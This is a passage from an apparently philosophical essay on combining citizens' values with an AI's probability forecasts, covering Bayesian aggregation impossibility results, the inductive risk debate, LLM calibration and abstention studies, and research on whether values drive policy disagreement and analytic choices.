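The town replaces their beliefs with the AI's forecast and uses the average of their utilities as its own. That average is −1.5 whether the trial works or fails, because in either case one resident's utility is +1 and the other's is −4. The expected utility is therefore −1.5 whatever probability the AI supplies, and the town rejects a policy that both residents support. Giving one resident more weight doesn't help unless that resident gets more than four fifths of the total weight.

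Anna favours the trial only if its chance of working is above 0.8, and Ben only if it is below 0.2. If they both believed the AI's forecast, at least one of them would turn against the trial, and both would if the forecast were between 0.2 and 0.8.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved that this kind of conflict is general. They considered groups that choose by expected utility and set four conditions:

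1. The group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities.
2. The group's utilities depend only on its members' utilities.
3. If all members hold the same probabilities, the group adopts them.
4. The result is always Pareto optimal, so the group never chooses one option when every member prefers another.

The only procedures that can meet all four are dictatorial about beliefs, which means that the group always takes its probabilities from one particular member. Even with a dictator, the group would still reject the trial, since the averaged utilities give −1.5 with Anna's probability as well. Later versions of the theorem cover utilities too. According to Metschl's *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, a group that respects every unanimous preference must take its utilities from one member if the members' beliefs differ enough, and its probabilities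 from one member if their utilities differ enough. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* finds that two people whose utilities depend on the state can compromise only under very restrictive conditions, even if their utilities can be identified.

The division of labour gives up condition 1, because the town's probabilities come from an AI and not from the residents. It also gives up condition 3, because the AI may disagree with all of the residents. Such disagreement can be reasonable. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back. An observer privately asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is likely to be even. Both say it is unlikely, so each must have drawn a white ball and assumed that the other drew a black one. The observer can conclude that the total is two, and is right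 to reject their unanimous opinion even though both reasoned well. An AI with information from many people could be in the same position as the observer.

Anna and Ben disagree about both facts and values, but two people who want the same thing can run into a similar conflict. Nehring's *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (2005) describes two partners considering an investment that returns ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. The investment is worth making if the chance of success is above 10%. One partner gives the events chances of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, so each puts success at 9% and would refuse. If they settle on 0.5 for each event separately, the chance of success is 25% and they invest. The conflict comes from settling the parts of a judgment separately and then combining them, which the division of labour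 also does.

### Spurious unanimity

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) reply that a group has no good reason to respect agreements like Anna and Ben's. They describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. For each, winning is worth 1, not fighting 0 and dying −5, so he prefers to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6 (about 83%). Each puts his own chance at 85% or more. They can't both be right, and if they had similar beliefs there would be no duel. Gilboa and colleagues use Mongin's term "spurious unanimity" for agreements like this, in which disagreements about facts and values happen to cancel out.

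They therefore weaken condition 4. The group has to follow its members' unanimous verdict on two options only if they all agree how likely each option's outcomes are. In their formal version, if everyone is indifferent between two such options, so is the group. They prove that a group meets this condition exactly when its probabilities are a weighted sum of its members' probabilities and its utilities are a weighted sum of its members' utilities, so no member has to be a dictator.

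The division of labour fits this result if we count the AI as a member of the group and give it all the weight on probabilities and citizens all the weight on utilities. The town then has a consistent way to decide, but it must ignore agreements that depend on beliefs the AI doesn't share.

It isn't always clear whether an agreement is spurious. Mongin extends the idea to cases where everyone agrees on the facts. In his example, everyone in a poor country knows that a new bridge would both end its traditional way of life and make the poor better off. One group wants the first result and dislikes the second, the other feels the opposite, and both support the bridge on balance. Mongin thinks that their agreement doesn't bind anyone either. This goes too far, since coalitions of people with different aims are a normal part of politics, and no one in this coalition would change sides after learning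 more. A test that Metschl takes from the philosopher Isaac Levi is more useful. Under this test, the group should respect a shared preference if each person would still hold it after adopting anyone else's probabilities. Support for the bridge passes, but support for the high street trial fails because Anna's expected utility would be −3.5 if she adopted Ben's probability.

An official who calls an agreement spurious also has to know what people believe, and choices don't reveal this when utility depends on the state. Anna's probability times her utility is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if the trial works and 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4 if it fails. She would make the same choices if she gave the trial a 0.5 chance of working and had utilities of +1.8 and −0.8. Ben would make the same choices if he also gave it 0.5 and had utilities of −0.8 and +1.8. On this description they agree about the facts, their averaged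 utility is +0.5 whether the trial works or fails, and the town should go ahead. The averaged utility has changed from −1.5 to +0.5, reversing the verdict, although their choices are the same. The official can learn which description is right only from what Anna and Ben say about their beliefs.

### Which rules survive

Weighted sums also have a defect, which *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) illustrates with a variant of the duel. There are three possibilities: the first man is stronger, the second man is stronger, or the second man has a better weapon. The first man gives them probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and the second gives them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. The averages are 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40.

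Then everyone learns that neither man has a better weapon. The group's opinion now depends on whether it averages before or after this news. If the group revises its existing averages by Bayes' rule, the chance that the first man is stronger becomes 0.50/0.60, or 83%. If the two men revise their own probabilities and the group then averages the results, the chance is 72%.

A geometric average avoids this. For each possibility, the group multiplies the two men's probabilities and takes the square root, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The chance that the first man is stronger is then about 80% in either order. Dietrich proves that, with three or more possible states, only one family of rules meets three requirements: the group revises its preferences by Bayes' rule, small changes in members' preferences don't change the group's preferences abruptly, and the group follows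 unanimous verdicts when its members share all their beliefs. These rules take a weighted sum of utilities and a weighted geometric average of probabilities.

His unanimity requirement is even weaker than the one Gilboa and colleagues use, because people can share a belief for conflicting reasons. Two voters may both be sure that Brexit harms the British economy, but one thinks government advisers said so and were right, while the other thinks the advisers denied it and were wrong.

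The trial is still rejected under Dietrich's rules, because the geometric average of Anna's and Ben's probabilities is 0.5 and the averaged utilities still give −1.5. A town that relies on a single AI has only one set of probabilities to revise, so it needs no average. It would have to choose between the two kinds of average if it combined several AIs or mixed an AI's forecasts with residents' own.

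### Legitimacy when forecasts replace beliefs

Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the gentlemen's agreement doesn't justify the duel, not that the duel should be forbidden. Mongin also separates the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the principle that political decisions are legitimate only if they originate in the people. If everyone votes for the same president, some of them for tactical reasons, the president is legitimately elected even though many voters preferred someone else. He thinks spurious agreement is probably a problem for democratic sovereignty, but not serious enough to call the principle into question. Similarly, Anna's and Ben's votes for the trial are poor evidence that it would be good for them, but that doesn't entitle an official to cancel it.

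The AI's accuracy doesn't justify canceling it either. The same forecast would have produced −1.5 even if the AI had picked it at random. The town gets that result because it averages what Anna and Ben want but sets aside what they believe. A better forecaster would not make this any more acceptable to them.

Metschl suggests a defence of setting people's beliefs aside. A liberal society owes respect to its members' values, but it is less clear that it owes the same respect to their beliefs about facts. This defence is plausible for an official choosing on people's behalf. But Metschl adds that people might insist on their unanimous choice even when they know how differently they each arrived at it.

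Nehring thinks the answer depends on whose decision it is. The two investors are risking their own money, and they disagree with the combined figure of 25% as much as with each other, so overriding them is hard to defend. But Nehring argues that unanimity counts for little when a group shares responsibility for a decision about someone else. For example, three judges may all think that a defendant owes no damages, each because a different legal condition is missing, even though a majority finds that each condition is met. Most town policies fall between these cases. A speed limit affects the residents who vote on it, but also children and visitors, who have no vote.

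Gilboa and colleagues worried that governments would use the impossibility theorem as an excuse. If there is no acceptable way to combine everyone's views, a president with a narrow majority may feel free to ignore the minority. Their own result removes that excuse, but an official who dislikes a popular policy could use it as a new one by calling the policy's support spurious. To justify that claim, the official would have to show that supporters hold conflicting beliefs and that they would withdraw their support if they accepted the forecast.

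Publishing the forecast before the vote is safer. If the AI gives the trial a 0.5 chance of working and Anna and Ben believe it, they will both vote against the trial, and the decision will be theirs. If they don't believe it, they will vote for the trial, and at least one of them will be disappointed. The town could still let the formula decide if its residents had agreed beforehand, knowing that it might someday overrule all of them.

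## Whether accepting a factual claim requires a value judgment

The expected utility formula takes the AI's probabilities as given and then applies citizens' values. Critics of the value-free ideal think values enter earlier, when someone decides that the evidence for a factual claim is good enough. Their main argument is the argument from inductive risk. If they are right, an AI that tells residents "The town's well is safe" has already relied on a judgment about how bad it would be to be wrong.

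### Rudner's argument

The American philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the best-known version ("qua" means "in the role of"). Others had argued that science involves values because people choose to do science at all, choose which problems to study, and bring their personal leanings to work. Rudner thought this was weak. Defenders of value-free science could reply that the choices come before the research starts and that the leanings are a fault to correct. He wanted to show that values are part of scientific reasoning itself:

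1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgments as part of their job.

Rudner argued that we would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but would accept on weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He thought the point applied to all of science, not just quality control, and he wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

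Statisticians make the same kind of decision when they choose a significance level. At the 5% level, a test will wrongly indicate an effect in 1 out of 20 cases where there is none. Rudner quotes a textbook's admission that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

In this argument, values help to settle only how much evidence is enough. Heather Douglas recounts in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that the philosopher Carl Hempel, who introduced the term "inductive risk", held that a value judgment can neither support a hypothesis nor count against it. For example, residents' hope that their well is clean is not evidence that it is.

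### How the costs of error set a threshold

Suppose solvent from the old factory may have reached the town's well, and an AI gives this a probability of p. If the town declares the well contaminated and it is clean, residents pay for bottled water they don't need. Call the cost of this false alarm F. If the town declares the well safe and it is contaminated, people fall ill. Call the cost of this miss M. The expected cost of declaring the well contaminated is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of declaring it safe is p × M. Declaring it contaminated is the better choice when

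p × M > (1 − p) × F

which we can rearrange as

p > F/(F + M)

All that matters is how bad the two errors are relative to each other. Ann thinks a miss and a false alarm would be equally bad, while Bob thinks a miss would be nine times as bad as a false alarm. The AI gives a probability of 0.3.

| | F | M | Threshold | Expected cost of "contaminated" | Expected cost of "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
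| Ann | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Bob | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.7 |

Ann should treat the well as safe and Bob should treat it as contaminated, even though they both believe the AI. If the AI had just said "The well is safe," it would have used a threshold closer to Ann's than to Bob's without telling either of them.

Institutions set their thresholds differently for the same reason. Douglas gives the example of emergency rooms, which treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients to miss very few real heart attacks. Courts make the opposite choice and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

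Values don't always give an exact threshold. Critics appeal to social values because evidence alone leaves the threshold arbitrary, but Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025), in *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds*, reply that social values leave it arbitrary too. Bob would probably struggle to explain why a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm rather than eight times, which would raise his threshold from 0.1 to 0.11. The difference doesn't matter much when the AI's probability is 0.3, because any ratio above 7 to 3 leads to the same verdict.

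### Jeffrey's reply

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected Rudner's first premise. He thought scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave it to others to act on those probabilities.

His main example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor is deciding whether to give it to a child, and a vet is deciding whether to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child. In that case, accepting the hypothesis "This batch is free of live virus" would be wrong for the doctor's purpose, and rejecting it would be wrong for the vet's. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for every less serious use. If the scientist reports a probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each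 apply their own threshold.

Jeffrey thinks the problem is worse for general scientific laws, which people use in so many different decisions that it makes no sense to ask how bad a mistake would be. He therefore uses Rudner's premise, that accepting a hypothesis requires weighing the consequences of error, to argue that accepting hypotheses can't be the scientist's job. Nobody can weigh those consequences for every use at once.

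His proposal is almost the same as the division of labour between AI and citizens. The AI would publish 0.3 and leave Ann and Bob to reach different verdicts about the well.

Jeffrey admitted that his view had great difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and it would be hard to apply. It also looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without assigning them a probability. Some philosophers, including Hatchwell (2024) in *Individual values and inductive risk*, still defend versions of Jeffrey's view.

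### Whether stating a probability is already accepting something

Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3. That hypothesis could also be wrong, so the scientist has to decide whether the evidence for it is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

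Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, sides with Rudner. An estimate of uncertainty may itself be wrong, and someone has to judge whether the chance of that is low enough. She thinks reporting uncertainty moves the value judgment into the estimate, where people are less likely to notice and discuss it.

Jeffrey has the stronger argument about private belief. A person can be unsure whether it will rain without first accepting a claim about exactly how unsure they are. Dressel argues in *Inductive risk* that inductive risk doesn't show that an idealised reasoner who follows the rules of probability perfectly can't avoid making moral or political judgments.

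But publishing a number is an action that can do harm. Suppose the AI's 0.3 is based on a single water sample, and a second sample could easily bring it down to 0.05. Somebody has to decide whether to publish now or to test again while residents keep drinking the water. That decision depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, also uses the difference between private and public decisions to complete Rudner's argument.

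Steele adds that the form in which advisers must report forces them to make value judgments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, calls an outcome "likely" if its probability is at least 66%. An adviser whose evidence supports a probability between 60% and 70% must decide whether to write "likely". If a missed warning would harm readers more than a false one, the adviser has a reason to use the word. An AI that gives exact percentages avoids this problem, but the problem returns when someone asks for a summary in plain words.

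### Values in the data behind a probability

Douglas thinks that scientists take inductive risks long before they reach a conclusion. They may choose an unsuitable method, record an observation wrongly, or interpret their data with a false background assumption. Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic chemical. Researchers gave three groups of rats different doses and kept a fourth for comparison. After two years they killed the rats and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three groups of experts re-examined the slides and came to different conclusions about how much cancer the rats had.

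In a set of 50 slides, for example, 10 might clearly show tumours, 30 might be clearly healthy, and 10 might be borderline. An expert who counts the borderline slides as tumours gets a cancer rate of 40%, while one who counts them as healthy gets 20%. Missing real tumours makes dioxin look safer and leads to weak regulation, while seeing tumours that aren't there leads to costly, unnecessary regulation. Douglas argues that experts should consider how bad each of these results would be when they classify a borderline slide. Such classifications affected policy in Maine, which weakened its water standards with the help of an industry-sponsored re-examination.

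A better test can reduce both kinds of error, but with any given test, reducing one kind increases the other. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) argue in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that no formal method can resolve such trade-offs.

Researchers also can't always estimate how much an early choice affects the result. Douglas mentions studies that use death certificates to find out what people died of. The certificates are particularly unreliable for soft-tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer. Nobody knows exactly how often they are wrong, so researchers can't adjust the final probability to account for the errors.

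The philosopher Eric Winsberg makes a similar argument about climate models. Modellers who worked harder on average temperature than on rainfall produced programs that are better for some purposes than for others, and later modellers built on their code. After decades of such choices, nobody can say how the old priorities affect the probabilities today's models produce.

These cases are a more serious problem for Jeffrey than the argument about whether stating a probability is accepting one. He imagined a scientist who starts with evidence and works out a probability, but in the dioxin study the experts needed judgment to say what the evidence was.

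### Betz's defence by hedging

Gregor Betz argues in *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) that scientists can avoid these value judgments by making weaker claims. In the imaginary dioxin study, they could report that between 20% and 40% of the rats had cancer, or that the rate is 40% if borderline slides are counted as tumours. They could also repeat the analysis with several models or significance levels and publish all the results. Unlike Jeffrey, Betz doesn't require probabilities, and he complains that Winsberg and others treat them as the only way to express uncertainty.

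Betz defends the value-free ideal on democratic grounds. He argues that experts whose findings contain moral assumptions help set society's goals, which is a job for institutions with a democratic mandate. He also doubts that every arbitrary choice involves a value judgment. A scientist could settle an uncertain case by rolling a die, and it is hard to say what moral view that would express. He thinks Douglas makes a stronger argument, that scientists shouldn't settle such cases arbitrarily when people could get hurt.

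Douglas replies that hedging also takes judgment, because someone has to decide that the remaining uncertainty is too small to mention. She thinks this is always a moral decision. Betz doubts that such cautious claims carry a substantial risk of error.

How much hedging helps depends on how wide the range is and where people's thresholds are. Suppose the AI reports that the probability of contamination is between 0.2 and 0.4. The whole range is above Bob's threshold of 0.1 and below Ann's threshold of 0.5, so it is as useful to them as an exact figure. A range of 0.05 to 0.6 would be much safer to assert, but it contains both thresholds, so neither of them could use it to decide what to do. A useful answer would require a narrower range, which is more likely to be wrong. Betz's method therefore removes many value judgments, but someone must often still judge how much risk of error is worth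 taking for a useful answer, which again depends on how bad the consequences of a wrong or unhelpful answer would be.

### Whether AI comes closer to Jeffrey's ideal

Jeffrey mentioned that a scientist could make a separate decision for each use instead of publishing a single probability. A human adviser could hardly do this for 50,000 residents, but an AI could. If Bob told it that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it would advise him to treat the well as contaminated. Ann would get the opposite advice based on the same probability of 0.3.

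AI researchers have arrived at the same kind of formula as Rudner's critics and defenders. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) consider a language model that gets 1 point for a right answer, loses L points for a wrong one, and gets nothing for saying "I don't know". It should answer only if its chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 9, the threshold is 0.9, which is also how sure Bob would need to be that the well is clean. They note that how bad an error is depends on the context and is subjective. For example, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. They propose telling the model the penalty along with the question.

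To follow Jeffrey's proposal, an AI should give the same probabilities however serious the consequences are. Its probabilities should also be calibrated, meaning that things it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on exam questions and varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100. The models' stated confidence hardly changed, as Jeffrey would want. But their confidence was far too high on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Gemini 3 Flash was 89% confident on average, and its confidence was off by about 50 percentage points.

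The models were also bad at deciding when to answer. They answered almost every question even when the penalty was so high that they should usually have declined. When the researchers instead applied the formula to each model's stated confidence, every model's score improved. At high penalties on the same exam, GPT-5-nano went from −0.69 to almost zero on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. A model can also score zero by never answering. Still, the result supports Jeffrey's arrangement, since the models did better when they supplied only the probabilities and the formula determined whether to answer.

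Four other models tested by Kalai and colleagues, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, did somewhat better. They declined to answer more often when the stated threshold was higher. But with penalties of 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, all four would still have scored better by never answering.

Developers can train models to be more cautious, but they have to decide how cautious. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that training with different penalties for wrong answers produces models with different levels of caution. A developer who picks the penalty therefore decides, for every user, how sure the model must be before it answers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) criticises earlier training methods for building in a fixed attitude to risk, and proposes one that lets users set this threshold themselves.

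Training a model to give good probabilities involves a subtler choice, which *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes explicit. Imagine users with different thresholds t, each of whom wants an answer only if the model's confidence p is at least t. The model gets +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 2t − 1 for staying silent. If the users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the model's average reward is

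V − (p − V)²

where V is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. This common way of scoring forecasts therefore treats every threshold as equally important.

Whatever spread of users the developer assumes, the model does best by reporting its real probability, as long as there are some users at every threshold. But the assumed spread affects which mistakes matter most. A developer who assumed that most users had thresholds near 0.1, like Bob, would penalise a model heavily for giving 0.05 when it should have given 0.15, and only slightly for giving 0.45 when it should have given 0.55. A perfect forecaster would give the same probabilities whichever spread was assumed, but a real one makes mistakes, and the developer's assumptions about users influence where it makes them.

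### Where values still enter an AI's probabilities

Value judgments can enter through the labels in an AI's training data. Suppose a developer trains an AI to recognise tumours from slides that experts have classified. If those experts counted borderline slides as healthy, the AI will learn to do so too. Its probabilities could be perfectly calibrated against their labels and still be too low by the standards of experts who would have called the same slides tumours. A good score against those labels would show only that the AI agrees with the experts who made them.

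Someone also has to decide which data are worth paying to collect, and that choice can affect what people do. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) applies the argument from inductive risk to whether an algorithm's training data are sufficient. Suppose 5 of 100 wells are contaminated. An AI with only that information gives each well a 0.05 probability of contamination. Another AI, which also has groundwater data, gives 20 wells a probability of 0.2 and the other 80 a probability of 0.0125. If 4 of the 20 and 1 of the 80 turn out to be contaminated, both AIs are perfectly calibrated. But for the 20 riskier wells, only the second AI would lead Bob to stop drinking the water.

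Developers also make value judgments when they decide how readily an AI should refuse to answer. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty C for refusing a question that has an answer, since the user then has to look for help elsewhere. The confidence threshold for answering becomes (L − C)/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. If L is 9, the model should be 90% sure before answering when C is 0, but only 70% sure when C is 2.

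The researchers tested 20 models on 15,000 questions, half of which the models should have declined to answer. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash 62%, but Gemini scored higher, 0.82 against 0.73, when the score took the seriousness of errors into account. The ranking of the models changed substantially when the researchers set a very high penalty for refusing. AI judges decided how serious each error would be. On a sample of 1,500 questions, their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with a ranking by 25 people, so the two groups' judgments of seriousness were similar but not the same.

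A user may not be able to find anyone who made a value judgment. Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, considers people who rely on opaque algorithms or follow conventions without thinking about them. Their own values may not affect the result, but the values of institutions or of people in the past may. So an official who reads "0.3" from a screen could be passing on the priorities of whoever labelled the training data.

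Inductive risk also affects the decision to trust the AI at all. "This AI predicts better than people" is a factual claim, and accepting it too easily or too reluctantly can do harm. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a contest to predict how people's lives turn out, in which the predictions were poor. If we wrongly conclude that lives are hard to predict, governments may miss a chance to make policies more effective and consistent, while if we wrongly conclude that they are easy to predict, governments may waste money on algorithms and harm the people they meant to help. Residents can use scores to see how accurate the AI has been, but they still have to judge how accurate it needs to be. A town that would lose a lot by relying on a bad forecaster has reason to ask for a longer record before deferring to one.

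A talk at the AAP 2026 Conference, a philosophy meeting in Australia, made a point similar to Špecián's, that scientists who advise governments report probabilities and also help choose which policies and outcomes to compare.

### Whose values should fill the gaps

Rudner thought that scientists should state precisely which value judgments they were making. He also hoped for a science of ethics that would tell them which ones to make, though he expected it to take many generations. Until then, scientists might use their own values. *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* argues that concern for society's good counts against having individual scientists weigh social consequences in their work.

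Relying on an AI developer's values may be worse. Three groups of experts disagreed about the rat livers, which showed that the slides were hard to read. If every laboratory used the same AI, they might all classify each borderline slide the same way, and nobody would learn that the classification was open to dispute.

The philosopher Andrew Schroeder argues that scientists should use the values of the public or its representatives, even when the scientists don't share those values. This fits the division of labour well, but Ann and Bob have different values. Each can use their own threshold for a private decision, such as whether to drink the water, but the town has to make one decision about whether to close the well. As with the speed limit, residents could argue about the ratio and vote on it instead of averaging their answers.

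Another proposal is that an adviser may rely on a value only if all reasonable citizens could accept it as a basis for political decisions. This is a test of public reason, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls. It would rule out calling the well safe to protect one company's profits, or because of a religious doctrine that many residents reject. It wouldn't settle the dispute between Ann and Bob, since a reasonable person could accept either ratio.

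Advisers can also disclose the values they used. Betz points out that Douglas herself recommends making findings conditional on stated value assumptions, which he considers compatible with the value-free ideal. The two sides therefore disagree less about practice than their arguments suggest. But a long list of assumptions doesn't help residents who can't tell which ones affected the answer.

AI could make disclosure more useful because it can easily repeat an analysis. It could estimate the risk from the well twice, once counting every doubtful water sample as contaminated and once counting them all as clean. If the two estimates were 0.25 and 0.35, Ann and Bob could ignore the difference. If they were 0.05 and 0.3, Bob's verdict would depend on how the AI treated the doubtful samples, and the town would have a reason to decide that question itself. Choices made during the AI's training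 are much harder to check this way, since a developer would have to retrain a large model to find out what difference they made.

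## How values and factual estimates are linked in practice

Arguments about inductive risk show how values could influence an estimate, but only evidence can show whether they do and by how much. The division of labour between AI and citizens also depends on why people disagree about policies. A trusted forecaster could end many political disputes if people mostly expect different results, but few if they mostly want different things.

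### Why people disagree about policies

In a 1953 essay, *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, the American economist Milton Friedman judged that disinterested citizens in the West disagreed about economic policy mainly because they predicted different consequences, and much less because they held different basic values. His example was the minimum wage, where he thought supporters and opponents both wanted poor workers to earn a living wage. Supporters predicted that a legal minimum would raise low pay, while opponents predicted that it would put so many people out of work that the poor would be worse off. Friedman thought better economics could settle that dispute.

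In the speed limit example, Friedman's typical disagreement would be between two residents who would both accept up to 250,000 extra hours of travel to avert one death. One expects the lower limit, which adds a million hours of travel, to avert 2 deaths, and the other expects it to avert 12. The first votes against it and the second for it, but they would vote the same way if they believed the same forecast. Ann and Bob, by contrast, accept the same forecast and vote differently.

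Friedman offered no survey to support his judgment, but he accepted that evidence could refute it. Victor Fuchs, Alan Krueger and James Poterba tested it on economists in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (1998). They surveyed 65 labour economists and 69 specialists in taxes and public spending at 40 leading American research universities. The economists gave their opinions of policy proposals, estimated the relevant economic quantities, and answered questions about values, such as how to trade efficiency against equality. For example, they estimated how much teenage employment would fall if the minimum wage rose by 10%. The median estimate was 1%, and the average was higher, at about 2%, because some economists expected much bigger losses.

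On Friedman's account, economists' estimates should have predicted which policies they supported. Fuchs and colleagues found that policy positions were more closely related to values than to estimates or party membership. This is evidence against Friedman, but it probably overstates the role of values. A single number only crudely measures what an economist expects a policy to do, and crude measurement makes any relationship look weaker than it is. Answers about values can also contain predictions. An economist who says that equality matters more than efficiency may partly mean that redistribution does little harm to efficiency.

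In *Understanding Tax Policy* (2021), the economist Stefanie Stantcheva surveyed large representative samples of Americans about income and estate taxes. She asked what they expected higher taxes to do to the economy, who they thought would gain and lose, what they considered fair, and how they saw the government. Support for taxing the rich more heavily was linked mainly to people's views on fairness, on government and on who would gain, and much less to what they expected to happen to the economy.

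Stantcheva also showed randomly chosen respondents short videos. One explained how taxes redistribute income, another explained how they can discourage work, and a third covered both effects and the trade-off between them. The two videos that explained redistribution raised support for more progressive taxes, but the one that covered only the effect on work made little difference.

People changed their minds when they learned who gains from a tax, but hardly did when they learned how taxes affect work. Both are factual questions, so these results don't fit a simple choice between predictions and values. A likely explanation is that a fact changes people's minds only if it concerns an outcome they already care about. If the town's residents care more about noise than about travel time, a rough forecast of noise could change more votes than an excellent forecast of travel time.

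In a newer experiment, described in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Auer and colleagues, 2022), 161 researchers in 73 teams studied whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Before the work began, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be relaxed or made tougher, and whether they expected immigration to reduce that support. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) analysed the data for 158 of these researchers. Nearly half strongly favoured relaxing the laws, and 55% thought that immigration somewhat reduces support for welfare. The paper's *Supplementary Materials* (2026) give a correlation of only −0.08 between the two answers, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

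Researchers who disagreed about policy hardly differed on this one prediction. They may have differed more about other effects of immigration, such as those on wages or crime. It also isn't obvious whether this prediction should make someone more or less supportive of immigration. A commenter on the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* remarked that some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will weaken support for welfare.

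Friedman's claim looks too strong on this evidence, at least for economists and American taxpayers. This does little damage to the division of labour, which leaves weights to citizens anyway. It would be a bigger problem if people's values also changed their answers to factual questions. An adviser's estimates might then reflect the politics of its makers or users, even if the adviser never recommended a policy.

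### How the same data can give different answers

Researchers have to make many choices before they can answer a question with data. Suppose a neighbouring town lowered its speed limit. It had 6, 6 and 12 road deaths in the three years before the change, and 6 in the year after. Deaths fell by half compared with the year before the change, but by a quarter compared with the average of all three earlier years, which is 8. An analyst who leaves out the third year, because a single bus crash killed 6 people, will find no fall.

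A competent analyst could defend any of these comparisons. Statisticians call this freedom analytic flexibility, or the "garden of forking paths". It can affect results even when analysts are honest. An analyst who likes the lower limit may find a fall of a quarter, think it plausible and stop there, while one who dislikes it may get the same figure, wonder about the unusual third year and keep looking.

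The teams in the immigration experiment had the same freedom and much more data. They used the International Social Survey Programme, which asks people in many countries whether their government should provide things such as jobs, health care and housing. Each team first reproduced an earlier study that had found no effect of immigration on support for these policies. The organisers then told them to extend it however they thought best.

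The 71 teams that Borjas and Breznau analysed produced 1,253 statistical models estimating how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. Most estimates were close to zero, but a tenth were −7.1 percentage points or lower and another tenth were +5.2 points or higher. These extremes are hard to believe. About 80% of respondents in 2006 supported the programmes on average, so an effect of −7.1 points would mean that a rise from 5% to 15% immigrants would nearly eliminate that support.

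### Whether researchers' politics affected their results

Borjas and Breznau sorted the teams by their members' views on immigration policy. They counted 31 teams as pro-immigration, 31 as moderate and 9 as anti-immigration. The average estimate was +0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams, where 0.01 is one percentage point of support. The size of the gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams depends heavily on how one calculates it:

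| Method | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all models | 0.033 | not given |
| Each team counts equally, no other adjustment | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Adjusted for academic discipline, skills, experience and team size | 0.085 | 0.031 |

The standard error measures how much an estimate could vary by chance. A gap of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.03 could easily be due to chance, but the adjusted gap of 0.085 is nearly three times its standard error. Most of the increase in the gap comes from adjusting for discipline. Sociologists and political scientists learn different methods, so Borjas and Breznau wanted to compare teams with similar training.

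They traced about two thirds of the adjusted gap to combinations of five choices: whether to merge the survey questions into one score, whether to include every country, whether to include the 2016 survey, how to model differences between countries and years, and whether to measure the stock of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad) or the flow (net arrivals per year). Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest average estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest.

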